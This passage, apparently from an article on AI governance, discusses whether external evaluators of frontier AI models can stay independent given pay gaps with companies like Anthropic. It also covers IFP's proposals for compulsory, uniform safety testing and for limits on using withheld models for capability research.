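Karpf doubts that such outsiders can stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and evaluators who work beside its staff for a fifth of that may soon want to join them. If Anthropic's backers paid the evaluators more, the evaluators would depend on those backers, much as the auditor Arthur Andersen depended on Enron. METR refuses payment for its pre-release tests, but that does not reduce the difference in pay. A government could collect a fee from all frontier companies, use it to pay evaluators well, and make them wait before joining a company they had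 examined.

IFP wants any policy to avoid putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage. A rule that took effect only when a company reported a dangerous result would disadvantage them, because the companies that tested least would be the last to slow down. Compulsory tests with the same thresholds for every company would be fairer. A government could also forbid a company to use a withheld model for capability research until the public had access to it. The company could still study the model's safety, but it could not use the delay to get further ahead.
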